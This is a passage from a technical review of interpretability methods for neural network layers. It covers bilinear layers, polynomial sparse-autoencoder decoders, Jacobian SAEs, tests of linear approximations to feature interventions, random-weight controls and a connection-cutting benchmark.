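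Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes. Those for the digit 5 included its horizontal top stroke in two positions. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs. Keeping only a handful per digit preserved nearly all of the accuracy. Adding masks built from the eigenvectors to images lowered accuracy more than adding randomly shuffled masks did, which shows that the directions matter to the classifier.

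Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose correct answer was known. The task came from a public challenge to find the hidden rule of a classifier, which answered "true" for images resembling either one particular "1" or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear network on the same task and found that its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector contained the target image. The rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same response to a pattern and to its negative.

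For their language experiments, they used a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained TopK SAEs on the input and output of an MLP layer, then used the layer's weights to compute how input features interact to affect each output feature. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that promote negative words such as "bad". Both kinds of feature have negligible interactions with themselves, so the output feature needs both kinds to be active, as in an AND gate.

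The eigenvalues of this feature fit the pattern for a product, with two outliers at 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation from these two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's activation at 0.66 overall and at 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so the example shows that the method can find an AND-like computation, but not how common such computations are.

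They also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate output features in general, in this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. A computation that needs few eigenvectors is easier to inspect, but it is not necessarily a conjunction, since the square of a single feature needs only one.

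The result also depended strongly on the dictionary. In the largest model, training an SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE that seems fully trained, judging by its reconstruction error, may therefore still misrepresent the layer's interactions.

### More than one layer

One bilinear layer can multiply only two features at a time, so an AND of three features needs a second layer. Two layers in sequence produce products of up to four inputs, three layers produce products of up to eight, and writing out every term soon becomes impossible. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) shows that some exact calculations remain feasible because they can be done layer by layer. Its measure of similarity between two networks uses only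 the weights, and equals 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

They tested it on an image classifier that had learned a backdoor, labeling any picture with a small black diamond as a "9". Comparisons of the classifier's outputs on clean images missed the backdoor, while the weight-based measure detected it and located it in the output for "9". The method also covers attention, but only after the softmax is replaced with products. The measure shows whether two networks differ, which is useful for checking an explanation but doesn't provide one.

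Multiplicative layers might also learn cleaner interactions. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the interaction matrix changes during idealised training towards a known target. If the matrix starts small and lines up with the target's main directions, each direction is learned independently, so one could later remove a component without disturbing the rest. Experiments on modular arithmetic and other tasks with a known algebraic structure support this. However, there is no such target matrix for language, and the proof relies heavily on the assumption of alignment.

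### Multiplication in the dictionary

In an ordinary SAE, each feature always contributes the same direction. *PolySAE* keeps the usual linear encoder, followed by TopK or a similar rule, but extends the decoder to

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

Here zᵢ is the coefficient of feature i and aᵢ is its usual direction. The vector bᵢⱼ is an extra direction that appears when features i and j are both active, and cᵢⱼₖ is the equivalent for three features. Training also sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

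A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. For GPT-2 small, PolySAE instead forms 64 weighted sums of the coefficients, squares them and assigns one output direction to each square. The cubic term uses cubes of such sums. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters. But all the pair directions bᵢⱼ then lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, out of the activation's 768, so the decoder can't give every combination an independent meaning.

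The PolySAE experiments covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, with 64 active features per token. Each model had three kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK (which applies the limit across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The main test used the single feature that best separated two classes of text as a classifier. PolySAE raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 8 points on average across six datasets and all twelve comparisons.

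The table averages results across the three kinds of SAE for each model. Its last column comes from adding the reported gains from using five features instead of one.

| Model | Ordinary SAE, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | Advantage with one feature | Advantage with five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
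| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The advantage is smallest for the largest model, where it almost disappears with five features. With TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead. Four models from three families are too few to establish a trend with size, but the benefit may not carry over to much larger models.

The extra terms did not improve reconstruction. The reported error was lower in only three of the twelve comparisons, all with Matryoshka SAEs, and higher in seven. PolySAE can represent everything an ordinary SAE can, so its error should have been clearly lower if the activations contained much multiplicative structure that sums miss. The gains in classification must therefore come mainly from learning different features, which the product terms may encourage during training.

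The researchers also tested whether the decoder had merely learned which features tend to appear together. In GPT-2 small, the strength of a learned pair interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of two features' coefficients in an ordinary SAE. The low correlation rules out a simple explanation based on frequency, but it does not show that the interactions are meaningful, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

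The best-known example is the word "Starbucks" in a sentence about espresso and beer. PolySAE activates one feature for "star" and another for "coffee" or "tea", and their product adds a direction that neither feature has alone. The ordinary SAE activates a feature for company names such as Apple and Google. Other pairs combine "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically modified", and "surgery" with a feature for transgender topics in "gender reassignment surgery".

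To go beyond selected examples, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well texts with both features active matched the concept the pair suggested. Of 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions, 12% scored above 0.9. Rating weakly interacting pairs the same way would show how much these scores depend on the interaction, since any two features active in the same sentence may suggest a sensible combination.

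*PolySAE* also reports an intervention in which the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the intended combined word became more likely. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model completed a prompt about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE features worked better than ordinary ones for 21 of 27 such concepts. However, the added vector was aᵢ + aⱼ, the sum of the two first-order directions, so the experiment supports the quality of the individual features but does not test the product term.

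### How an activation arises and how to describe it

Bilinear layers and polynomial decoders both multiply features, but a bilinear layer is part of the model, so each entry of its tensor is part of the computation that produces the output. PolySAE's decoder is added by the researcher and multiplies features after the model has already produced the activation. A good fit therefore shows that a product is a convenient description of the activation, but doesn't show that the model computed that product.

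GPT-2 could have stored a "Starbucks" direction as a fact about the name and added it when the word appeared. If the encoder's "star" and "coffee" features both responded to that direction, the decoder could use their product to improve the reconstruction, even though the model never multiplied them. Conversely, a bilinear layer may compute "not" times "bad" and write the result along a separate direction, which an ordinary SAE then represents as a single feature with no products.

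Bilinear autoencoders are also descriptions of this kind. The latents in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) are quadratic functions of the activation, whereas PolySAE multiplies features that a linear encoder has already found. One group of these bilinear latents arranges the first digits of years in a circle. A later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), does not test removing such latents from the model and leaves that to future work.

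Transcoder features can describe a layer's outputs without matching how the layer computes them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Features that closely matched a single neuron of the original layer had a stable counterpart in it. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match the layer's Jacobian. An SAE decoder's training data contains even less information about how activations arose, because it includes only activations at one point, whereas a transcoder is trained on a layer's inputs and outputs.

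### Layers with a further nonlinearity

Most deployed language models do not use bilinear layers. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common gated layer is SwiGLU, which appears in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Its hidden units compute SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the input. If features j and k drive g with strengths gⱼ and gₖ, and u with strengths uⱼ and uₖ, the unit's mixed second derivative is

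SiLU′(g)(gⱼuₖ + gₖuⱼ) + SiLU″(g)·u·gⱼgₖ.

At g = 5, SiLU′ is about 1.03 and SiLU″ about −0.02, so the unit is almost bilinear. At g = −5, both are close to zero and the unit is nearly off. At g = 0, both are 0.5, and the interaction depends on u. A SwiGLU layer is roughly a bilinear layer whose units switch on and off, so the weights alone no longer determine the interactions on a given token.

One reply is to train bilinear models from the start. Pearce and colleagues compared small transformers on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that the two kinds of layer performed about equally well in larger models,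 with about 500 million parameters. Replacing the attention as well increased the data needed by about 4%. In smaller models the multiplicative versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for the standard design.

These reductions in performance are small, but the models are far smaller than current frontier models. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some reduction. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) shows that a gated layer can approximate a function of one variable with many separate pieces of parabolas, so its error can fall with the cube of the number of parameters. A bilinear layer with one input produces a single parabola, however many hidden units it has. It needs further layers to represent anything more complicated, which makes its interactions harder to read.

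Fine-tuning could convert an existing model. SwiGLU's gate uses the function z·sigmoid(βz) with β = 1, which becomes linear when β reaches zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama over 120 million tokens, then trained it on 280 million more. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained the same way with its gates unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. The fine-tuning used one graphics card and a tiny fraction of the three trillion tokens used to train the original. But the result is a new model, and the interactions in its weights may differ from those in the original.

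The last option is to approximate the original layer by a quadratic function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best such approximation of ordinary and gated layers when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The quadratic coefficients are then half the layer's average Hessian, so the method is a global counterpart of SmoothHess. For a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, but Belrose and Rigg had to train it further because the exact solution for realistic inputs was too large to compute.

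Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the method to transformers, but their experiments cover only digit images, which a mixture of normal distributions describes well. Sparse language features are a harder case because a conjunction that occurs on one token in 10,000 contributes very little to the total variance. A quadratic could therefore explain 95% of the variance and still miss the conjunction entirely.

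## Does a linear approximation predict what a change to a feature does?

A Jacobian entry describes the effect of only very small changes to a feature, while interpreters usually care about larger ones, such as removing the feature. A linear approximation predicts the effect of a larger change by multiplying the entry by the size of the change. The case for JSAEs depends on how accurate these predictions are.

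### Tests on Jacobian SAEs

Farnik and colleagues tested the approximation on their own dictionaries in two ways. First, they held all but one of a token's active input features at their actual coefficients and varied the remaining one from 0 to 5 (or to one more than its actual value, if that was higher). They recorded how the coefficient of one active output feature changed. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were zero on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, many with a jump at the threshold. Only 2% had neither shape, and the slopes of most of these changed slowly.

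The second test subtracted 1 from an input coefficient, whose median value is 2.5, and compared the size of the resulting change in the output with the Jacobian entry. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and for 97.5% of pairs in a layer of Pythia-70M.

These results are good evidence that near-zero entries do not routinely coincide with large effects. One likely reason is that each of the 32 features supplies only part of the input to each hidden unit, so weakening one feature moves few units past the bend in their activation function. The dictionary also matters, because straight lines were noticeably more common with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

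However, the 97.7% gives every pair the same weight, and most pairs in a JSAE have almost no effect on each other. For those pairs, a prediction of no change would also have been nearly right. In most of the cases where the linear prediction failed, the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output changed a lot, because the output feature was close to a threshold and the subtraction pushed its coefficient down to zero. TopK is the only step that can produce such a jump. Suppose an output feature has a score of 1.05 and the highest score that misses the selection is 1.00. If the Jacobian entry is 0.06, subtracting 1 from the input lowers the score to 0.99. The output feature then drops out, and its coefficient falls by 1.05 instead of 0.06.

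With 1,024 active pairs, a failure rate of 2.3% means about 24 wrong predictions per token, which is a lot for a method meant to leave only a few important dependencies among those pairs.

### What changing one feature at a time misses

Both tests change a single input, which seriously limits their use for finding conjunctions. The product ab is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so a layer of such products would score 100% on both tests.

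The table shows this for three functions at a = b = 2.5, the median coefficient. The gate is the AND gate g from earlier, rescaled to output 1 at this point. The product also outputs 1 there. Each cell gives the predicted change followed by the actual change.

| Change | Sum: 0.8a + 0.8b | Gate: ReLU(0.8a + 0.8b − 3) | Product: 0.16ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 from a, predicted from the slope | −0.8, −0.8 | −0.8, −0.8 | −0.4, −0.4 |
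| Remove a, predicted from the slope | −2, −2 | −2, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Remove both, predicted by adding the actual effects of removing each | −4, −4 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |

Subtracting 1 from a does not distinguish either conjunction from the sum. The linear prediction holds for the gate because the gate's output reaches zero only when a falls to 1.25, and subtracting 1 leaves a at 1.5. Setting a to zero distinguishes the gate from the sum, but not the product. Only setting both features to zero distinguishes the product from the sum.

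Farnik and colleagues' first test does vary the input down to zero. But the curve it would produce for the gate is flat up to a threshold and linear above it, which puts the gate in the same 10% as outputs that cross a TopK cutoff. Some of that 10% could be AND gates. Farnik and colleagues regard this group as fairly unproblematic because the Jacobian is still accurate on part of the range, but the threshold is the part of interest when looking for a conjunction.

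Whether an MLP layer is likely to contain hidden products depends on how its units combine. If both features change, by Δa and Δb, the output changes by approximately

JₐΔa + J_bΔb + ½HₐₐΔa² + ½H_bbΔb² + Hₐ_bΔaΔb.

Changing one feature at a time gives information about the first four terms but not the last. Farnik and colleagues also measured second derivatives, but only those with respect to a single feature, like Hₐₐ and H_bb. These were effectively zero for the vast majority of curves.

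In an MLP layer, the terms are not independent, because they come from the same hidden units. In the notation used earlier for the feature Hessian, one unit contributes

Hₐₐ = vφ″wₐ², H_bb = vφ″w_b² and Hₐ_b = vφ″wₐw_b.

It follows that Hₐ_b² = HₐₐH_bb, so a single unit with no curvature along one of the features has no mixed derivative either. For many units, Hₐ_b² is at most HₐₐH_bb if vφ″ has the same sign for all of them. In such a layer, the one-feature tests would rule out any strong interaction that second derivatives can measure.

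The argument fails when the signs differ, as in the two-unit bilinear layer that computes ab as [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4. The units' curvatures in a and in b cancel while their ab terms add, so the output changes linearly when only one feature changes. GELU units can do almost the same thing, because GELU(z) is about 0.5z + 0.4z² for small z. Two GELU units that read a + b and a − b, with opposite output signs, give approximately a multiple of ab plus a term linear in b.

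Training can produce a similar arrangement. In Newgas's small networks for pairwise ANDs, with the typical weights given earlier, the mixed terms all have the same sign, while the terms for each feature alone have both signs. But the cancellation is incomplete. With the second input on, the output rises from 0 to 0.84 as the first input goes from 0 to 0.6, then more slowly to 1 as the first input reaches 1. The slope at that point is only 0.4, so a linear approximation predicts that removing the first input lowers the output by 0.4, but the actual drop is 1. A test that removed one feature at a time would therefore detect this circuit.

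The evidence from JSAEs bounds the amount of AND-like computation in a layer only to the extent that curvatures do not cancel. How much they cancel in language models is unknown.

### Features that enter and leave the selection

Li's study of public SAEs on small Pythia models tests the complete removal of a feature, and it also counts output features that were inactive before the change. It examines attribution graphs, which use first derivatives to connect features at one layer to features at the next. The standard way to predict an intervention's effect from such a graph is to multiply each derivative by the change in the input feature and add the result to the output coefficients. This assumes that the same output features remain selected.

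A linear approximation assumes that the next layer's SAE keeps selecting the same features. With TopK dictionaries, removing one feature usually breaks this assumption. It changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Reducing the feature's coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in about 20% to 25% of cases.

Li explains these changes with a quantity called the margin, which measures how far a feature's score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection. Let θₖ be the k-th largest score, the lowest that TopK keeps, and θₖ₊₁ the next one down. The margin of a feature with score p is

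p − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) if it is selected, and p − max(θₖ, 0) if it is not.

With k = 2 and scores of 3.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 0.2, the second feature has a margin of 0.1 and the third −0.1. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the two features swap places. The second coefficient drops from 2.4 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 2.4. The standard graph predicts 2.3 for the second and 0 for the third.

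Li measures such errors by dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the true change in the coefficients. This ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. In the example, it is 0.98 for the standard graph, even though the graph predicts the scores exactly.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all output features, including unselected ones, and then applies TopK again. The table gives the median errors for four of the pairs studied.

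| Pair of SAEs | Feature removed, same selection | Feature removed, selecting again | Coefficient cut by a tenth, same selection | Coefficient cut by a tenth, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

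The standard graph's error has two sources. The curvature of the model's own block makes the predicted scores wrong, and reselection makes the coefficients wrong even if the scores are right. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the block is linear along the intervention, so all of the margin graph's error comes from curvature. For TopK dictionaries, reselection is the larger source. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, averaged over the removals that changed the selection.

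The ReLU dictionary doesn't have this problem, because a ReLU coefficient starts from zero when its feature becomes active, whereas a TopK coefficient jumps to the cutoff. At least one feature became active or inactive in 69% of the removals, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two dictionaries also differ in training software, context length and possibly amount of training data.

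Li's results therefore support part of Farnik and colleagues' claim. When only one feature changes, the model's computation is close to linear, even across a whole block with attention and normalisation. Most of the nonlinearity comes from the dictionary used to describe the result. The block's curvature matters more for larger changes, because Li's bound on the error in a score grows with the square of the change's size.

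The error of 0.739 may be compatible with the 97.7%, because the two experiments differed. Li used public SAEs that had not been trained for sparse Jacobians, and studied a whole block instead of one MLP layer. Li's interventions were also mostly larger for a feature of typical strength, since removing it takes away its whole coefficient, while subtracting 1 takes away 40%. Farnik and colleagues considered only output features that were active before the change, so a feature that the change activated could never count as a failure.

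Output features may even drop out at similar rates in the two papers. Farnik and colleagues' failure rate of 2.3% among 32 active outputs is about 0.7 failures for each input feature they weakened. In Li's main Pythia-70M pair, about 1.1 of the 16 selected features dropped out per intervention, averaged over removals, halvings and reductions by a tenth. A feature that drops out counts as one failure among many input-output pairs, but it can make up most of the total change in the coefficients. The Jacobian is therefore fairly good for listing individually negligible dependencies, but not for predicting the next layer's features after an intervention.

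But selecting again does not save computation. For the 48 interventions Li timed at one token position, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, while rerunning the block for each intervention took 2.9 milliseconds. The margin graph is more useful for explaining the errors than for replacing the exact calculation.

### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the model

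Li tested whether more accurate predictions of the coefficients give more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. The task was subject–verb agreement, where a model should prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is". Li measured behaviour as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each intervention on a feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Li put the predicted coefficients into layer 4, ran the rest of the model and compared the result with the true effect of the intervention.

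Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's average error was 0.285 and the standard graph's was 0.146. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than this baseline despite its better coefficients.

The explanation is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the example above, two features swap places after their scores change by only 0.1. If their directions are perpendicular, the swap moves the reconstructed activation by 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4. The real activation may move much less, and the reconstruction error must then change to make up the difference. In the public TopK dictionaries, the features that entered and left produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation (medians for each pair). Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value, so it could not cancel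 the excess.

This makes the high rate of reselection less worrying for claims about the model, because many swaps change the dictionary's description of an activation much more than they change the activation. It also means that correctly predicting which features enter is not evidence that the model uses them. The result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but Li found a similar problem when predicting features two layers ahead. Converting the first block's predicted change into features and back before the second block gave errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A single derivative through both blocks, without this conversion, gave an error of 0.053, so the linear approximation also worked well across these two blocks and the conversion caused most of the error.

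### How strong a change can be

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how far a linear approximation holds for the model's final output. They used SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. They steered each model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation at the last prompt token, and used the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability to make the linear prediction.

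The linear prediction was almost perfect for very small steps. Larger steps were measured in multiples of the largest coefficient that each feature reached in the test prompts, and a prediction counted as failed if it was off by more than half its own size. Among features chosen by a statistical measure of importance, the prediction failed for 4% to 24% at one times the maximum, depending on the model, and for 65% to 74% at five times. Among features chosen by the slope of a regression, it failed for 7% to 15% at one times the maximum and 39% to 60% at five times.

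A change of one maximum is near the top of a feature's normal range, so the linear approximation is usually adequate for changes as large as those that occur naturally. Researchers who steer models often use much larger values, for which the gradient predicts the effects poorly.

Guo and colleagues' measure is rather lenient, though, because it misses the simplest kind of curvature. They added and subtracted the same step and compared the prediction with half the difference between the two outputs. If the output is a linear term plus a curved term cε² for a step of size ε, the curved term is the same in both directions and cancels. They note that the measure doesn't assess the effect in each direction separately.

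They also removed features one at a time, which does not have this problem. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Within a task, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. So a linear approximation can reliably predict the direction of an effect even when it doesn't reliably predict the size.

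### Changing two features together

None of these one-feature results can show whether features act independently. Li removed several features at once, as did Guo and colleagues, which is closer to a test of independence. In Li's main pair of SAEs, the margin graph's median error was 0.121 for one feature, 0.347 for two and 0.670 for all 16. Integrated gradients, which average the derivative along the path to the final input, reduced the error for two features to 0.0004 when combined with reselection. So the larger errors came mostly from curvature along the path. That curvature includes both each feature's own effect and the interactions between features. Li's experiment does not separate them, because it compared the joint effect with the sum of predicted single effects, not measured ones.

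Guo and colleagues estimated how much of the linear prediction's error came from interactions when they removed a task's selected features together. The error grew roughly with the square of the change in all four models, as expected from second-order effects, but interactions accounted for more than half of it only in Gemma-2-9B. The error was measured at the final output, after many layers of further computation, so these results do not show whether a particular MLP layer combined the features.

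To settle the question for one layer, one would remove pairs of input features and compare each pair's joint effect with the sum of the two measured single effects. The difference is the interaction contrast, up to its sign. If it were close to zero for nearly all pairs in a JSAE, the case for relying on the Jacobian would be much stronger. If a few pairs had large contrasts but straight one-feature curves, they would be the hidden products that existing tests miss.

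The test should use the output features' scores before TopK as well as their coefficients after it, because TopK can create an apparent AND by itself. Suppose two input features each add 0.4 to an output feature's score, bringing it to 1.3, and the highest unselected score stays at 1.0. Removing either input lowers the score to 0.9, so TopK drops the output feature. Its coefficient is 1.3 with both inputs and 0 otherwise, so the contrast of the coefficients is 1.3. The contrast of the scores is 1.3 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0, which is correct because the layer only added the two contributions.

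Such an experiment would take little compute. Running the MLP layer 529 times per token on a thousand tokens in Pythia-410M, and computing the scores of all 65,536 output features each time, requires about 40 trillion multiplications. A single modern graphics card should finish these in under a minute.

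## Does the sparsity come from the model or from the dictionary and the measure?

The same MLP layer can have a dense Jacobian with one pair of dictionaries and a sparse one with another. The measured sparsity also depends on how one counts connections. Before attributing the sparsity to the model, one needs to know how much of it would appear regardless of what the model had learned.

### A control with random weights

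Farnik and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with versions with random weights. A randomised model has learned nothing, so a method that detects learned computation should find much less in it. They trained ordinary SAEs and JSAEs on both versions and counted the Jacobian entries above small thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens. With either kind of dictionary, the trained model had fewer entries above the thresholds. The Jacobian penalty also reduced the count by a larger proportion in the trained model. Farnik and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

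Common measures of SAE quality often fail this kind of test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. They redrew the weights of some versions from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and another version used the weights from before training. They then scored the features with the same kind of automatic interpretability test that Farnik and colleagues used for JSAEs. In the larger models, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as those from the trained version. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the interpretability test can detect a lack of structure.

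One possible explanation is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and random layers may preserve or amplify this sparsity. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that both are plausible. In randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Good interpretability scores for JSAE features are therefore weak evidence that they reflect something the model learned. The Jacobian comparison is more informative because it did distinguish trained from random weights.

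### Smaller or sparser

A count of entries above a threshold also falls when every entry shrinks by the same factor. A reader of the JSAE paper pointed out in an online discussion that this could explain the difference between trained and random models. Suppose training only made the layer's output smaller. SAE decoder directions have length one, so a smaller output gives smaller output coefficients and smaller derivatives. If the output halves, entries of 0.3, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.012 become 0.15, 0.015, 0.0075 and 0.006. All four were above a threshold of 0.01, but only two still are, although the proportions between them are the same.

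The penalty's apparent advantage in trained models could arise in the same way. Suppose the penalty changes four entries of 0.04 in a trained model into one of 0.13 and three of 0.01. The number of entries above a threshold of 0.02 then falls from four to one. In a random model whose entries are three times as large, the same change turns four entries of 0.12 into one of 0.39 and three of 0.03, and all four stay above the threshold. Dividing the sum of the entries by the largest entry avoids this problem, because the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2 in both models.

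Even such a ratio depends on the units of individual features. Suppose output feature F depends on input feature G. One could stretch all activations along F's direction by a factor of ten and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model behaves as before. A new SAE would then give F coefficients ten times as large, and the entry linking G to F would also grow tenfold. This is like switching one measurement from metres to millimetres. A partial remedy would be to use

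Jᵢⱼsⱼ/tᵢ,

the percentage change in output i when input j changes by one percent. This number doesn't depend on the units of either feature, although a large enough stretch could change which features an SAE learns.

Farnik and colleagues anticipated the objection about overall size when they compared JSAEs with ordinary SAEs. They rescaled example Jacobians to the same L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) before comparing them. Their analysis of several norms, described earlier, also showed that most of the change was a real concentration in fewer entries. But both checks compare two kinds of dictionary on the same trained model. When comparing trained with random models, they report only threshold counts. In the online discussion, a coauthor agreed that this comparison needed more data and suggested dividing by a norm that mostly reflects the largest entries.

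The choice of random weights matters for the same reason. Weights from before training can differ in size from trained ones, which changes the Jacobian's entries regardless of any structure. To keep the size the same, Heap and colleagues matched the variance of the trained matrices, and the resulting random models resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained one did. Matching the variance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a layer's derivatives also depend on how its two weight matrices line up. The random-weights control therefore supports the claim that training makes Jacobians sparser, but it doesn't yet rule out a difference in size as the explanation.

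### Cutting connections instead of counting them

Fillingham and colleagues avoid thresholds in their SCALAR benchmark by cutting connections between two dictionaries and measuring the effect on the language model's output. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score each connection between an earlier and a later feature with integrated gradients, combined over 576 samples of data.
2. Keep the n strongest connections. To compute a later feature's coefficient, set every earlier feature without a connection to it to zero, then run the model's own layer and encode the result.
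3. Compare the language model's predictions with those of the original model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree.
4. Repeat this for 35 values of n and plot the KL divergence against n. The absolute score is the area under this curve, so lower is better.

SCALAR keeps or cuts each connection for all tokens at once, so it measures how many dependencies a layer has over a whole dataset, which the average count per token does not. Rescaling a feature can change the order in which SCALAR cuts connections, but not the damage from cutting a given set of them.

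The main test model has four layers and 216,000 parameters, and predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The table gives scores in thousands for dictionaries on either side of each MLP layer. In the last two columns, the score compares the cut version with the model running on both dictionaries without cuts, rather than with the original model. The JSAE columns show the best result across penalty strengths, chosen separately for each version of the score.

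| Layer | Ordinary SAEs, against original model | JSAEs, against original model | Ordinary SAEs, against uncut dictionaries | JSAEs, against uncut dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 | 102.7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 | 38.6 | 56.3 |

Against the original model, JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.5%, but the layer scores in their appendix add up to only about 1%. Choosing the best of 12 penalty strengths by the same score also favours the JSAEs.

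The advantage is small partly because this score includes reconstruction error. The area covers circuits with anywhere from one connection to all 262,144, so those with up to 1,000 make up less than half a percent of the range. Most of the area comes from circuits with tens of thousands of connections, where poor reconstruction probably does more damage than the missing connections.

The variant that uses uncut dictionaries largely removes this effect. The best JSAEs scored 77% to 91% lower than ordinary SAEs on it in three of the four layers. But a low score can also mean that the dictionaries describe the layer badly. In layer 2, the strongest penalty gave the best result, but its score against the original model was 2.6 times that of ordinary SAEs. A few connections could reproduce the dictionaries' output there, but that output was a poor substitute for the layer's real output. In layer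 3, JSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs at every penalty strength on both versions.

### Sharing features across layers

Dictionaries trained separately can create connections that have little to do with the model. A feature for French text before a layer might correspond to three features after it, for French news, recipes and poems. The model only passes the information along, but the dictionaries produce three connections instead of one.

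Fillingham and colleagues' Staircase SAEs reduce this duplication by sharing features. The dictionary at the first position has 512 features, and each later position reuses all the earlier features and adds 512 new ones. Each position has its own biases, which can switch off features that aren't needed there. Between 55% and 75% of the active features at a given position came from earlier positions.

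Staircase SAEs had a 19% smaller total area than ordinary SAEs across an MLP layer with its normalisation and skip connection, but a 29% larger area across whole transformer blocks, including attention. Their relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections, was better in both cases, by 60% and 63% respectively.

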